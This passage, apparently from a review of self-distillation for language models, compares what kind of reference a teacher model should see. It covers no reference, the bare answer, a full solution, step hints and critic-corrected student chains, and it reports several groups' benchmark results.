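A teacher given no reference produced more than half of the best gain on the held-out problems, and a wrong answer worked about as well as none. The polished solution added 1.3 points over no reference, but that difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for testing six kinds of reference. The content still mattered, since replacing a polished solution or a list of key points with one from another problem lowered the score by about two points. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, a complete trace added two points over no reference halfway through training, but by the end every version had fallen below the untrained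 model.

Researchers disagree about whether the answer alone or the full solution is riskier to show a teacher. Robert and Qader rank the answer as the riskiest, because the student can't reconstruct it and the teacher has nothing left to deliberate about. They cite an experiment by Yu and colleagues on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, in which a student scored 63.0% when its teacher had no privileged information, 59.5% when the teacher had the answer, and 71.3% when it had hints about the steps. Experiments by Kaur and colleagues support the opposite view. In those, full solutions caused the losses of up to 17%, while the answer alone left models close to their original scores.

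Yu and colleagues used a separate, stronger model as the teacher, while Kaur and colleagues used a copy of the student. Kaur and colleagues' experiment is therefore more relevant to self-distillation, and it suggests that the full solution is riskier than a bare answer for models that think at length. A bare answer may be safer for these models because it changes the teacher's predictions less. Tian and colleagues found that the full solution moved the teacher's predictions furthest from the student's at all three model sizes. Robert and Qader acknowledge that the literature only partly supports their ranking.

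Feedback on the student's mistake may be better than any of these. Robert and Qader report a comparison by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic model copied the correct steps of the student's chain and rewrote only the wrong ones. For the truck problem, the teacher would see the student's first line, followed by 2 + 3.5 = 5.5 in place of 2 × 3.5 = 7. Students trained this way scored 5.3 points higher than those whose teacher saw the reference solution, and 16.1 points higher than those trained with GRPO. The critique changed the teacher's predictions only at the errors, while the reference solution changed them throughout the chain, even where the student was right. However, the method requires a person or model to find the errors first.
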